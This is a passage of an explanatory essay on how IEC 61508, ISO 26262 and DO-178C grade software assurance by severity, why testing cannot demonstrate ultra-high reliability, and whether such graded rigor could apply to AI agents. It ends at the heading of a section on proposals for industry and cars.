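# Safety integrity levels and design assurance levels as templates for assuring AI agents

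## Why safety standards grade development effort instead of software failure rates

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control systems whose failure can hurt people, such as those in chemical plants, cars and airliners. Three standards shape much of its practice: IEC 61508 for electronic and programmable control systems across industry, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and DO-178C for software aboard civil aircraft. Under all three, engineers assign a grade based chiefly on how much harm a failure could do, and the grade determines how thoroughly developers must specify, review, test and document the software. The grade in IEC 61508 is the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. ISO 26262 uses the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, and civil aviation uses the design assurance level (DAL), from E to A. The most demanding grades are SIL 4, ASIL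 D and DAL A.

A developer who follows these standards produces extensive evidence about how the software was developed, but normally no measured failure rate for it. The omission can look like an evasion, since the same industries routinely calculate failure rates for valves and relays.

The method has lately attracted interest as a template for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (a neural network that produces text) that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, together with its system prompt, tools and surrounding software. The system prompt is the standing instructions that a deployer gives the model before any user input. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, for instance to look up an order or issue a payment. The surrounding software passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results, and it may block some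 requests. Most developers also keep a test suite, a set of tasks with success criteria, which they run before they release a change.

Could a developer grade an AI agent by the harm it might do, and require more careful work on its prompt, tools and tests at higher grades? Would the agent then deserve the trust people place in a flight computer? That depends on what the grades achieve for ordinary software and why engineers settled for them.

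### Random and systematic failure

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as excess pressure in a boiler. Severity is how bad that harm could be, regardless of how likely it is. Likelihood is harder to assess, and it depends on what kind of failure produces the hazard.

A random failure has a physical cause such as wear. The contacts of a relay erode each time they switch, and eventually they stick. No one can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer can run a thousand identical ones, count the failures and state a rate that will hold for the next batch. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the specification, the design or the code, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. Suppose a furnace controller divides by the difference between two temperature readings. Every copy of the program will crash whenever the readings are equal,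 and running it on a new computer will not fix the fault.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) argues that a failure rate is as meaningful for the furnace program as for the relay. The term "systematic" misleads people about this because it describes how a fault turns into a failure once the triggering input has arrived. When that input will arrive is uncertain, so the next failure is uncertain too. The problem with software failure rates is practical, because nobody can run enough tests to establish them at the levels that safety requires.

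### The arithmetic of testing

The best-known statement of that trouble, published in 1993, comes from two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They model a program that runs over and over, as flight control software does, typically 10 to 100 times a second. Each run takes an input from the outside world and returns a right or a wrong answer. Let p be the probability that an input produces a wrong answer, and suppose that p stays constant. Let K be the number of inputs per hour and t the length of the mission in hours. The program gets through the mission only if it handles all Kt inputs correctly, so the probability of at least one failure is

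P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

For small p, this is very nearly 1 − e^(−Kpt), the formula engineers use for components that fail at a constant rate. If p changed during the mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each moment, which would take even more testing.

Now take a requirement of the kind that aviation imposes: a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. At ten inputs a second the program handles 360,000 inputs on the way, so p may not exceed about 2.8 in a million billion. Put in terms of time, the program must run for 10 billion hours between failures on average. A tester can shorten the wait by running many copies at once. If testing stops at the first failure, the expected duration is 10 billion hours divided by the number of copies, and Butler and Finelli tabulate the outcome:

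| Units on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten units on test. Even the last row makes the method look more practical than it is, because a single failure is poor evidence. If a test stops at one failure and has a 5% chance of rejecting a good system, it has a better than even chance of accepting a system ten times worse than required. To cut that chance to about 1%, the tester has to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 units.

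The US Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the one-in-a-billion figure to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave a target of one in 10 million for all systems together. It then assumed at most a hundred separate ways for systems to cause a catastrophe and divided the target equally among them, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each. That is ten times looser than Butler and Finelli's example, which spreads the same probability over ten hours. It would cut every test time in their table by a factor of ten, but testing a single unit would still take more than 100,000 years.

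Passengers have reason to want a rate this low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that rate would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

Testing works for modest reliability targets, so the argument against it applies only to extreme ones. The target for a protective system, such as the one that shuts down a reactor, is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails on an occasion when it is needed. By Littlewood's figures, about 4,600 consecutive demands without a failure give 99% confidence that this probability is no worse than one in a thousand, and 46,000 give the same confidence for one in ten thousand. Engineers ran a test of the larger size on the protection software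 of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can exercise quickly.

### Whether other evidence can close the gap

Developers have evidence about a program's reliability besides the result of its final test. They have watched it improve, may have seen earlier versions in service, and know how their own team works. In 1993, the software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini examined how far each kind of evidence could extend a reliability claim beyond what the final test supports.

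A reliability growth model takes the intervals between successive failures, as testers find and repair one fault after another, and extrapolates the trend. Such models have become fairly accurate for ordinary software, but debugging brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure was 289 seconds after 40 failures, and testing to that point had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, and testing had taken 70 times that long. Testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults are rare and hard to find, and repairing each one improves reliability only slightly. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

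Butler and Finelli made the same kind of extrapolation to the aviation target. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.0008 after the sixth. On the generous assumption that this trend held indefinitely, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor treats the repaired program as a new one and counts only the running time since the last change.

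According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some period without failing should give it an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of observation without failure. The operating record of a successful product has the same limit. Rushby's slides *Explaining Certification* give the example of the Airbus A320 family, which had operated for 100 million hours without a catastrophic failure of the kind in question. Taken alone, that record supports a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours, ten times the target rate, and it became available only after the aircraft had carried passengers for years.

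Evidence from operation is also valid only if the future resembles the past. In particular, the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs a system meets in real use and their frequencies, must stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program under one mix of inputs and calculate its reliability under another.

Good engineering practice has the advantage of being available as evidence before the product enters service. Littlewood and Strigini treat it as a statistical claim about a development method. If n products of the method have all met their reliability target, and the observer had no prior view of the method, the probability that the next product will meet the target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves one chance in twelve that the new product falls short, far too much doubt for a catastrophic hazard. Even this calculation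 assumes that the new project is similar to the old ones, though there is no accepted measure of similarity. It also assumes that the ten earlier products are known to have met the target, which nobody had established for most methods.

Hardware engineers can also use redundancy. If two components fail independently, the chance that both fail at once is the product of their individual failure probabilities. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, the chance that a majority fails on the same input is about three in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly,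 and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Using several versions did improve reliability somewhat, but finding out by how much in a particular case requires measuring the joint failures, which takes as long as measuring any other rare event.

Mathematical proof that a program meets its specification avoids the sampling problem, but the proof may contain an error or, more likely, the specification may not describe what the real system needs. Combining all these kinds of evidence helps, though less than one might hope. For the Sizewell B software, the assessors had records of the development process, extensive tests and a very large analysis of the code. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that this evidence did not justify the failure probability of one in ten thousand that the plant had originally required. It did justify one in a thousand, and a reassessment of the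 rest of the plant showed that this was enough.

Almost two decades after the first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their message still valid. Cheap computing had made it feasible to simulate very long tests, but it was now in doubt whether the simulation was faithful and whether the test oracle, which decides if each answer is correct, could be trusted. They also corrected a common misreading of their work, that no one could make a claim about software beyond a fixed limit, often given as a failure probability of one in ten thousand or one in a hundred thousand. They had never set such a limit, and how much anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the amount of testing someone will pay for.

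### From severity to required work

Butler and Finelli described a "terrible bind" in which either the requirement must be lowered to a level that tests can verify, or engineers must give up on showing by experiment that software meets it. British nuclear regulators leaned towards lowering the requirement. Under the guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini describe, no one could assume a failure probability below one in ten thousand for safety-critical software, and plants had to make up the difference with separate protection.

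Civil aviation kept its demanding requirement but gave up on showing by experiment that software meets it. The committee that wrote DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, examined methods for estimating the probability of errors remaining after verification. It concluded that none gave results that could be trusted enough, so it set no numerical requirements for those probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted", though they later conceded that some people considered this a caricature.

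The method starts from the severity of a failure, the one quantity that engineers can judge beforehand. They suppose that a function has failed and work out what follows for the aircraft and the people in it. They don't need to know why it failed, how often it will fail, or how the software works in detail. The FAA circular gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can bring down an aircraft near the ground. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the prediction. A pilot and an engineer can say what each would mean in the cockpit.

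According to the circular, developers of simple systems have traditionally found errors by exhaustive testing and direct inspection. For complex or highly integrated systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible because no one can determine all the system's states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Developers may then use development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the possible effects determines how rigorous that work should be. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, contains similar reasoning in a passage reproduced by LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools. Because historical data cannot supply the failure probability of a software function, assessors should consider how severe the potential harm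 is and how much control the software has.

Software that could cause worse harm should fail less often, but no one can show what its failure rate is. The reasoning behind the standards is that more careful development and checking should leave fewer faults, and fewer faults should mean fewer failures, so developers should do more of this work where the harm would be worse. The weak point is the step from careful work to a low failure rate, which rests on engineering judgement. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) call the connection indirect because assurance gives confidence that faults are rare, and from that people infer that failures will be improbable.

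A grade is thus a substitute for measurement. A label of SIL 4 or DAL A records how much harm engineers thought the software could do and what its developers did in response. It contains no observation of how often the software fails, even though IEC 61508 attaches numerical failure targets to its levels. In their 2011 note, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that the people who rely on IEC 61508 still could not agree on what can be claimed about a finished system because its developers followed the practices for a given SIL. They also thought that the standards tie the practices to the wrong kind of claim. Developers use reviews and proofs to try to remove every fault. A clean result is some reason to believe that the program may be free of faults, but it is no reason to say that the program fails once in 100 million hours rather than once in a million.

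Development effort may still be a reasonable substitute for failure rates. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability that engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate in advance, and notes that the service record of recent airliners has borne out the claims made before they flew. He contrasts this with the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were no less competent. As late as 2011, he and Strigini found hardly any hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chances of building reliable software, because almost nobody had collected it. Anyone who applies the method to AI agents starts with the same lack of evidence.

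## How IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and DO-178C turn severity into required work

All three standards turn a hazard into a list of tasks, but in different ways. ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, the general standard. DO-178C, the aviation standard, developed separately. The first DO-178 came out in 1982 and IEC 61508 only in 1998, although the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) presents DO-178C as another adaptation of IEC 61508. DO-178C differs from the other two in what its grades depend on, and from IEC 61508 in what its users may claim for a finished product.

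### IEC 61508: calculated hardware, prescribed software techniques

Engineers who apply IEC 61508 begin with the plant or machine as it would be without its safety systems. They list what could go wrong and estimate how often each event would happen and how much harm it would do. They then compare that frequency with the highest frequency the company or its regulator will tolerate, which is lower when the harm is worse. Protective measures have to reduce the frequency to the tolerable level, and the share of that reduction assigned to one electronic safety function determines its SIL.

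*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university course text, gives the example of a function that a plant needs once a year. If the function may fail on no more than one demand in 200, its probability of failure on demand is 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range. The hazardous event then happens about once in 200 years instead of every year.

IEC 61508 has one scale for functions that a plant needs less than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. A second scale, in dangerous failures per hour, covers functions that are needed more often or run continuously, such as railway signalling.

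| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The two scales roughly match for a function that faces one demand a year. If it fails on one demand in 10,000, it fails about once in 10,000 years. A function that fails dangerously once in 100 million hours has about the same failure rate, since a year has 8,760 hours. The scales stop at SIL 4 because the standard's drafters did not think a relatively complex system could do better. Lundteigen reports that some industries rule out even SIL 4 as unrealistic, while railways rely on it for many signalling functions.

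A SIL applies to a complete safety function, from the sensor through the controller to the valve or brake. For the hardware, engineers show by calculation that the function falls within its band. They take each component's failure rate from operating data, allow for how often technicians test it, and combine the results. They must also provide a minimum level of redundancy. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a SIL 2 function shuts a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. A single valve and a single controller are enough, but the designers have to add a second pressure sensor because the sensor is a complex device and only 85% of its failures are either harmless or detected by its own diagnostics.

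These calculations deal with random failures. For systematic faults, the standard uses systematic capability, rated from 1 to 4 like the SIL. The rating expresses how much confidence the development process gives that an element's systematic faults are under control. In general, a function can claim no higher SIL than the lowest systematic capability among its parts. A controller with a systematic capability of 2 is therefore not sufficient for a SIL 3 function, however reliable its circuits are. Manufacturers usually hire an outside certification company to confirm the rating.

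Software has no parts that wear out, so it can be rated only for systematic capability, which depends on the techniques used to develop it. The software part of the standard has tables that list techniques for each stage of development and rate them at each SIL. A developer who leaves out a "highly recommended" (HR) technique must explain why. A developer may replace a "recommended" (R) technique with a comparable one without justifying the choice. Anyone who uses a "not recommended" (NR) technique must justify it, and a dash means that there is no recommendation for or against the technique. The following ratings come from a draft of the first edition, IEC (1997).

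| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests derived from the specification alone | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Static analysis (examining code without running it) | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests designed around the structure of the code | R | R | HR | HR |
| Revalidating the complete system after a change | – | R | HR | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Probabilistic testing | – | R | R | HR |
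| Artificial intelligence for correcting faults | – | NR | NR | NR |

Where several techniques serve the same purpose, the tables let developers choose just one. To describe the software's architecture, for example, a developer may use a structured method, a semi-formal notation or a mathematical one. The 1997 draft rates all of these as highly recommended at SIL 4, so a SIL 4 project could omit the mathematical notation. The tables also don't give figures for how much each technique reduces failures.

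The numerical target nevertheless applies to the whole function, including its software. According to the draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures, but they may still claim that a function has achieved its target if they have met all the requirements. A SIL 3 rating thus combines a calculated failure probability for the hardware with an assumption, accepted by convention, that the software is good enough for the function to meet its target.

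An optional annex offers a statistical route for software that already has a history of use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces its figures. For 99% confidence at SIL 4, the software must have handled 460,000 demands without a failure, or have run without one for 4.6 billion hours, which is more than 500,000 years on one machine. These figures correspond to the strictest end of the SIL 4 band. At SIL 2, the requirement is only 4,600 demands, which many systems could reach. Daniels and Tudor object that the statistics assume the same chance of success on every run, whereas most programs store information that changes how they respond later. For example, a program with a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs can work correctly every time until then and fail on the next run.

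According to IEC (2026), voting on the final text of the new edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and the scope now addresses artificial intelligence. The 2025 draft refers to three classes of AI software. Developers can assess class I software with existing functional safety methods, and the standard applies to it as it stands. Class II software needs additional methods, which a separate technical specification supplies. The draft leaves class III software, for which nobody has identified adequate methods, out of its scope, but it allows a SIL for the hardware that runs this software.

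### ISO 26262: severity, exposure and controllability

The same fault in a car may be harmless in one driving situation and fatal in another. ISO 26262 therefore requires engineers to combine each malfunction with the situations in which it might occur, and to rate each combination in three ways.

| Rating | Classes |
|---|---|
| Severity | S0 no injuries; S1 light or moderate; S2 severe, survival probable; S3 life-threatening with survival uncertain, or fatal |
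| Exposure to the situation | E0 practically never; E1 very low; E2 under 1% of driving time; E3 1% to 10%; E4 over 10% |
| Controllability | C0 controllable in general; C1 at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm; C2 at least 90%; C3 fewer than 90% |

Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, and does not include how often the component fails.

A rating of S0, E0 or C0 means that no ASIL applies. The standard sets out the other 36 combinations in a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same results. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management (QM). Half of the 36 combinations result in QM and only one in ASIL D. The addition makes sense because each step in exposure or controllability represents roughly a factor of ten in probability, so adding steps amounts to multiplying probabilities.

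Take electric power steering, in which a motor adds force to the driver's effort. An engineering team might rate three of its hazardous events as follows:

| Malfunction and situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor steers by itself at speed on a main road | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| Motor stops helping at speed on a main road | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
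| Motor steers by itself while parking | S1 | E4 | C1 | 6 | QM |

In the first row, the car may cross into oncoming traffic before most drivers can react. In the second, the wheel becomes heavy, but nearly everyone can hold the lane. The team then writes a safety goal for each malfunction, such as "the motor shall not apply steering force that the driver has not requested". The goal takes the highest ASIL of any situation it covers, here D, and the hardware and software that fulfil it inherit that grade. One steering system may therefore contain work at several grades.

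The ASIL determines which methods apply, through tables much like those in IEC 61508. It also sets a numerical target for random hardware failures, but not for software. At ASIL D, hardware failures that violate the safety goal should occur less than once in 100 million hours.

Development at ASIL D is expensive, and the standard lets designers reduce the cost through ASIL decomposition, which splits a requirement between two parts of the system. The grades of the two parts must add up to the original grade, counting QM as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4. An ASIL D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. For the steering motor, one program could calculate the steering force at ASIL B, and a separate monitor, also at ASIL B, could cut power to the motor when the force is implausible.

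The split is valid only if each part can satisfy the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. Engineers have to analyse whether a failure of one part could cause the other to fail, and whether a single cause could make both fail. For example, if the program and its monitor read the same faulty sensor, the monitor will not detect the fault. Two copies of the same program are not sufficiently independent, because they contain the same faults. Separately written programs are more likely to be, though Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that their failures can also coincide.

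A decomposed system keeps its original grade. Engineers label the parts "B(D)" to show that grade, and they integrate and test the combined system to the ASIL D requirements. The target for random hardware failures also stays the same. Decomposition reduces the work of developing each part, but the safety claim then depends on the parts being independent, which engineers must argue for and cannot easily measure.

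### DO-178C: objectives for each software level

In civil aviation, a safety assessment of the whole aircraft system first classifies each way a function could fail by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The class determines the software's design assurance level, which DO-178C calls the software level. DO-178C then lists objectives, which are things developers must show about their product or process, for example that the source code complies with the requirements written for it. Some objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the developer of the item must do the check.

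| Failure condition | Typical effect | Level | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins, possibly injuries | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | D | 26 | 2 |
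| No safety effect | None that matters for safety | E | 0 | 0 |

The increases from level to level are very uneven. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, goes through the objectives one level at a time and shows where the increases fall. At Level D, developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They show that these agree with the requirements for the surrounding system, test the finished program against them, and keep every version under control. They do not have to show anything about the source code, so the program's inner workings can remain largely unexamined.

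Level C adds 36 objectives and extends the checks to the software's internals. Developers also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, and check those requirements, the software's architecture and the source code. Traceability is required throughout, meaning that developers record links from each requirement to the design, code and tests that satisfy it, and back again. Reviewers can use these links to find unimplemented requirements and code that no requirement calls for.

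Level B adds seven objectives. Three cover compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three cover whether requirements, architecture and code can be verified, and one sets a stricter criterion for testing. A larger change is that 13 more checks need independence. Four concern whether one stage of the work complies with the stage before it. The other nine concern the accuracy of requirements and algorithms, the data files that configure the program, and how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Level A adds two more objectives, a still stricter criterion for testing and a check on machine code that has no counterpart in the source. It also requires independence for another 12 checks.

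Effort and failure rate are only loosely connected, as the numerical targets for aircraft systems show. Under the FAA's circular on system design, a major failure condition may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion, which is 10,000 times less often. The corresponding move from Level C to Level A software adds nine objectives and 25 independent checks, but nobody derived those additions from the factor of 10,000. DO-178C states, in a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

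### Statement, decision and condition coverage

The stricter testing criteria concern structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests exercise. Under DO-178C, developers derive tests from the requirements, run them, and then look for code that the tests did not reach. An unreached line may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

Consider a simplified rule for spoilers, the panels that rise from an aircraft's wings after landing to help it slow down:

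```
if (on_ground && (armed || reverse_thrust)) {
    deploy_spoilers();
}
```

The spoilers deploy if the aircraft is on the ground and either the pilot has armed them or the engines are in reverse thrust.

*Statement coverage*, which applies at Level C and above, means the tests execute every statement at least once. One test is enough here, because the program reaches its only command when the aircraft is on the ground and the spoilers are armed.

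*Decision coverage*, added at Level B, means that every decision comes out true in at least one test and false in at least one other. A second test, with the aircraft in the air, achieves this.

*Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), added at Level A, means that the tests also show each condition changing the outcome by itself while the other conditions stay the same. Four tests do this:

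| Test | on_ground | armed | reverse_thrust | Spoilers deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `on_ground`, tests 1 and 3 only in `armed`, and tests 3 and 4 only in `reverse_thrust`. The outcome changes within each pair, so each condition affects the outcome as it should. If the programmer had mistakenly written `!reverse_thrust` (not in reverse thrust), tests 1 and 2 would still pass with full statement and decision coverage, but tests 3 and 4 would fail.

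MC/DC is a compromise between thoroughness and the number of tests required. Testing every combination of conditions takes 8 tests for three conditions and 1,024 for ten. MC/DC typically needs only one more test than there are conditions, which is 4 tests for three conditions and 11 for ten. ISO 26262 also highly recommends MC/DC for the individual units of a program at ASIL D.

Full coverage shows that the tests exercised the logic someone wrote, but the program may still be incorrect. Coverage will not detect a necessary condition that is missing from both the code and the requirements. The measure also requires decisions to be visible as separate conditions in the source code.

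### What the three schemes share and where they differ

| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the grade | Risk reduction needed, given severity and frequency | Severity, exposure and controllability | Severity of the worst effect |
| What receives the grade | A safety function | A safety goal and the parts that fulfil it | A piece of software |
| What rises with the grade | Numerical target, redundancy and rigor of technique | Rigor of technique and hardware targets | Number of objectives, independence and test coverage |
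| What developers may claim about software failure rates | The target counts as met if they have met all requirements | No figure | No figure |

The same degree of harm can require different amounts of work under different standards. In a car, a malfunction that could kill someone may need only ordinary quality management if the dangerous situation is very rare and most drivers could cope with it. In a chemical plant, a relief valve or another independent safeguard may provide so much of the risk reduction that the electronic function needs only SIL 1. Under DO-178C, the software level follows from the worst effect that the safety assessment attributes to the software, with no reduction for such factors.

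All three industries, however, give credit for independent components. Under IEC 61508, two sufficiently independent elements with a systematic capability of 2 can together count as 3, though combining elements never raises the capability by more than one. For aircraft, the rule is in ARP4754, a companion guideline for whole systems. If two independent components would both have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe, developers may build both to Level B, or one to Level A and the other to Level C.

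Much of the work is the same at every grade. At all four levels for which DO-178C sets objectives (D to A), developers must identify every version of every document and program, record problems, control changes and be able to rebuild an old release. The requirements for dealing with the certification authority are also the same at each level. Higher levels, however, put more documents under the stricter form of control. For the process industry, Lundteigen lists similar work required at every SIL: a safety plan, independent reviews, training, records of failures in service, and regular recalculation of the hardware's failure probability from those records.

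All three standards require more independence as severity rises, although the form varies. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an independent person may assess a SIL 1 system, while a SIL 4 system needs an independent organisation. DO-178C requires independence for particular checks, so that the person who wrote a requirement does not also decide whether the code meets it.

### What DO-178C takes for granted

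DO-178C does not explain why software that meets its objectives should be safe enough. An explicit explanation would be an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Holloway and Graydon wrote down the assurance case that the standard implies. They kept the standard's wording where possible, did not guess at reasons it omits, and judged the argument only after completing it.

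The main argument at Level D has two premises, that the high-level requirements accurately express what the surrounding system requires of the software and that the finished program satisfies those requirements. It concludes that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. Both premises concern correctness, and a correct program can still be dangerous, so the argument must assume that the system requirements already include everything needed for safety.

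A separate safety process has to make that assumption true. Its engineers identify the hazards, write the requirements that will control them, and assign the software level. They also review derived requirements, which software developers add during design and which do not come from any system requirement. For example, a developer might decide that the software should ignore sensor readings that last less than a tenth of a second. This could harmlessly filter out noise or hide the first sign of an emergency, and the software team may not be able to tell which. DO-178C therefore requires developers to send derived requirements to the safety engineers.

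The software process does not correct mistakes made in the safety process. Holloway and Graydon give the example of software that can cause a catastrophe but receives Level D by mistake. Its developers could meet all 26 Level D objectives, and critical errors would still be more likely to go undetected than at Level A. Bad requirements are just as harmful, because developers who follow the standard will implement them correctly.

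Daniels and Tudor found no case in which investigators blamed the loss of an airliner in passenger service on DO-178B software failing to implement its requirements. They did find accidents in which the software met its requirements. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway. Its spoilers and thrust reversers had deployed late because a requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software correctly implemented requirements that let it push the nose down after a single sensor failed. Even full structural coverage would not have exposed either flaw. The record is good evidence that requirements are now the weak point in aviation software, but weaker evidence of how much the standard's objectives contributed to safety, since these aircraft also had redundant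 systems, trained crews and long flight tests.

DO-178C has no objective that directly requires developers to show that their requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon believe that people in aviation understand well that the standard depends on good requirements, but they warn that DO-178C alone would work badly for other software communities where developers usually write their own requirements.

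Separately from the main argument, Holloway and Graydon collected the objectives that give people reason to believe the evidence, such as those for planning, configuration management and independent checks. Level A has the same main argument as Level B, and its additional objectives all serve to increase confidence that the software is correct. The evidence consists of plans, test results, trace records and other documents. The standard describes these documents as unambiguous, complete and consistent, but it does not always require anyone to demonstrate those qualities.

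Holloway and Graydon found it hardest to recover the reasoning that connects the objectives to the conclusion. In many places they could write only that meeting the listed objectives is sufficient for the level, because neither DO-178C nor its supporting document gives a reason. The committee that wrote the standard had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why, and least about why a given objective belongs at one level and not another. Anyone transferring the levels to another kind of system therefore has a list of tasks that experienced people endorse, but no agreed account of what each task contributes.

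Regulators have since tried to supply part of that account. EASA and FAA's *Abstraction Layer* (2023) reduces DO-178C and its counterpart for electronic hardware to 20 criteria, each with a stated reason and items graded over four safety levels. The criteria are meant for judging whether a standard from another industry could replace the aviation ones. The two agencies excluded artificial intelligence and machine learning because, they said, the difficulties there go far beyond development assurance and will require new concepts of "learning assurance".

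## The case for graded levels of rigor for agents

Similar grades could work for AI agents, mainly because engineers can assign a design assurance level from the consequences of failure alone. A language model's behavior is hard to predict from its billions of parameters, but an agent's list of tools shows what it can do, and people can judge how bad each action would be at the wrong moment.

### Why the grades might transfer

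Suppose a hospital uses the same language model in four agents. One tells visitors the opening hours, one books appointments, one sends patient records to other clinics, and one changes medication doses. All four may make the same kinds of mistakes, but the consequences range from a wasted trip to a death. A nurse and an engineer can rank the agents by how much harm a mistake could do without knowing how often the model errs or why.

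The ranking must reflect what an agent is able to do, which may be more than its job requires. If the booking agent's account also lets it delete the whole calendar, the engineers must consider a deleted calendar. They must also consider repeated errors, because one wrong booking is a nuisance, but an agent that works through 10,000 bookings overnight could disrupt a clinic for weeks. Limiting the booking software to 20 changes an hour would prevent this and let the engineers justify a lower grade. Grading therefore gives developers a reason to remove permissions that an agent doesn't need. The UK's Military Aviation Authority, MAA (2025), makes a similar point about machine learning in military aircraft, where design choices can make the AI component less critical.

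Grading also saves effort. A company with hundreds of agents cannot have an outsider study every change to every prompt, and the reviews would soon become a formality if it tried. Banks already grade their models for a similar reason. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), calls proportionality a cornerstone of its approach to AI, meaning that the effort should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system. An AI program may need no formal approval if someone independently verifies everything it produces, but it does need approval if people use its output unchecked in safety-related work.

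Independent checks matter at least as much for agents as for ordinary software. A developer who misunderstands what an agent should do will probably build that misunderstanding into both the prompt and the tests, so the tests will pass. Developers also tend to keep editing the prompt until it fits their particular tests. Tests that the prompt's author has never seen give better evidence. Some developers now have a language model write both the prompt and the tests, which may then share a mistake, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

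Shared grades would give buyers and auditors a common vocabulary. A factory can order a controller with a certified systematic capability of 3 and know roughly what the manufacturer had to do. A hospital buying an agent now has to interpret each vendor's description of how it tested the agent. With shared grades, the hospital could specify a grade in the contract, and an auditor would know which records to request.

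Many agent failures may have ordinary causes. Someone might edit a prompt without testing the change, give an agent too much access, or switch to a new model without noticing that it ignores an existing instruction. Reviews, version control and repeated tests can catch such errors whatever goes on inside the model. They are less likely to catch errors that originate in the model itself, because the faulty behaviour isn't written down where a reviewer could find it.

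### Proposals for industry and cars

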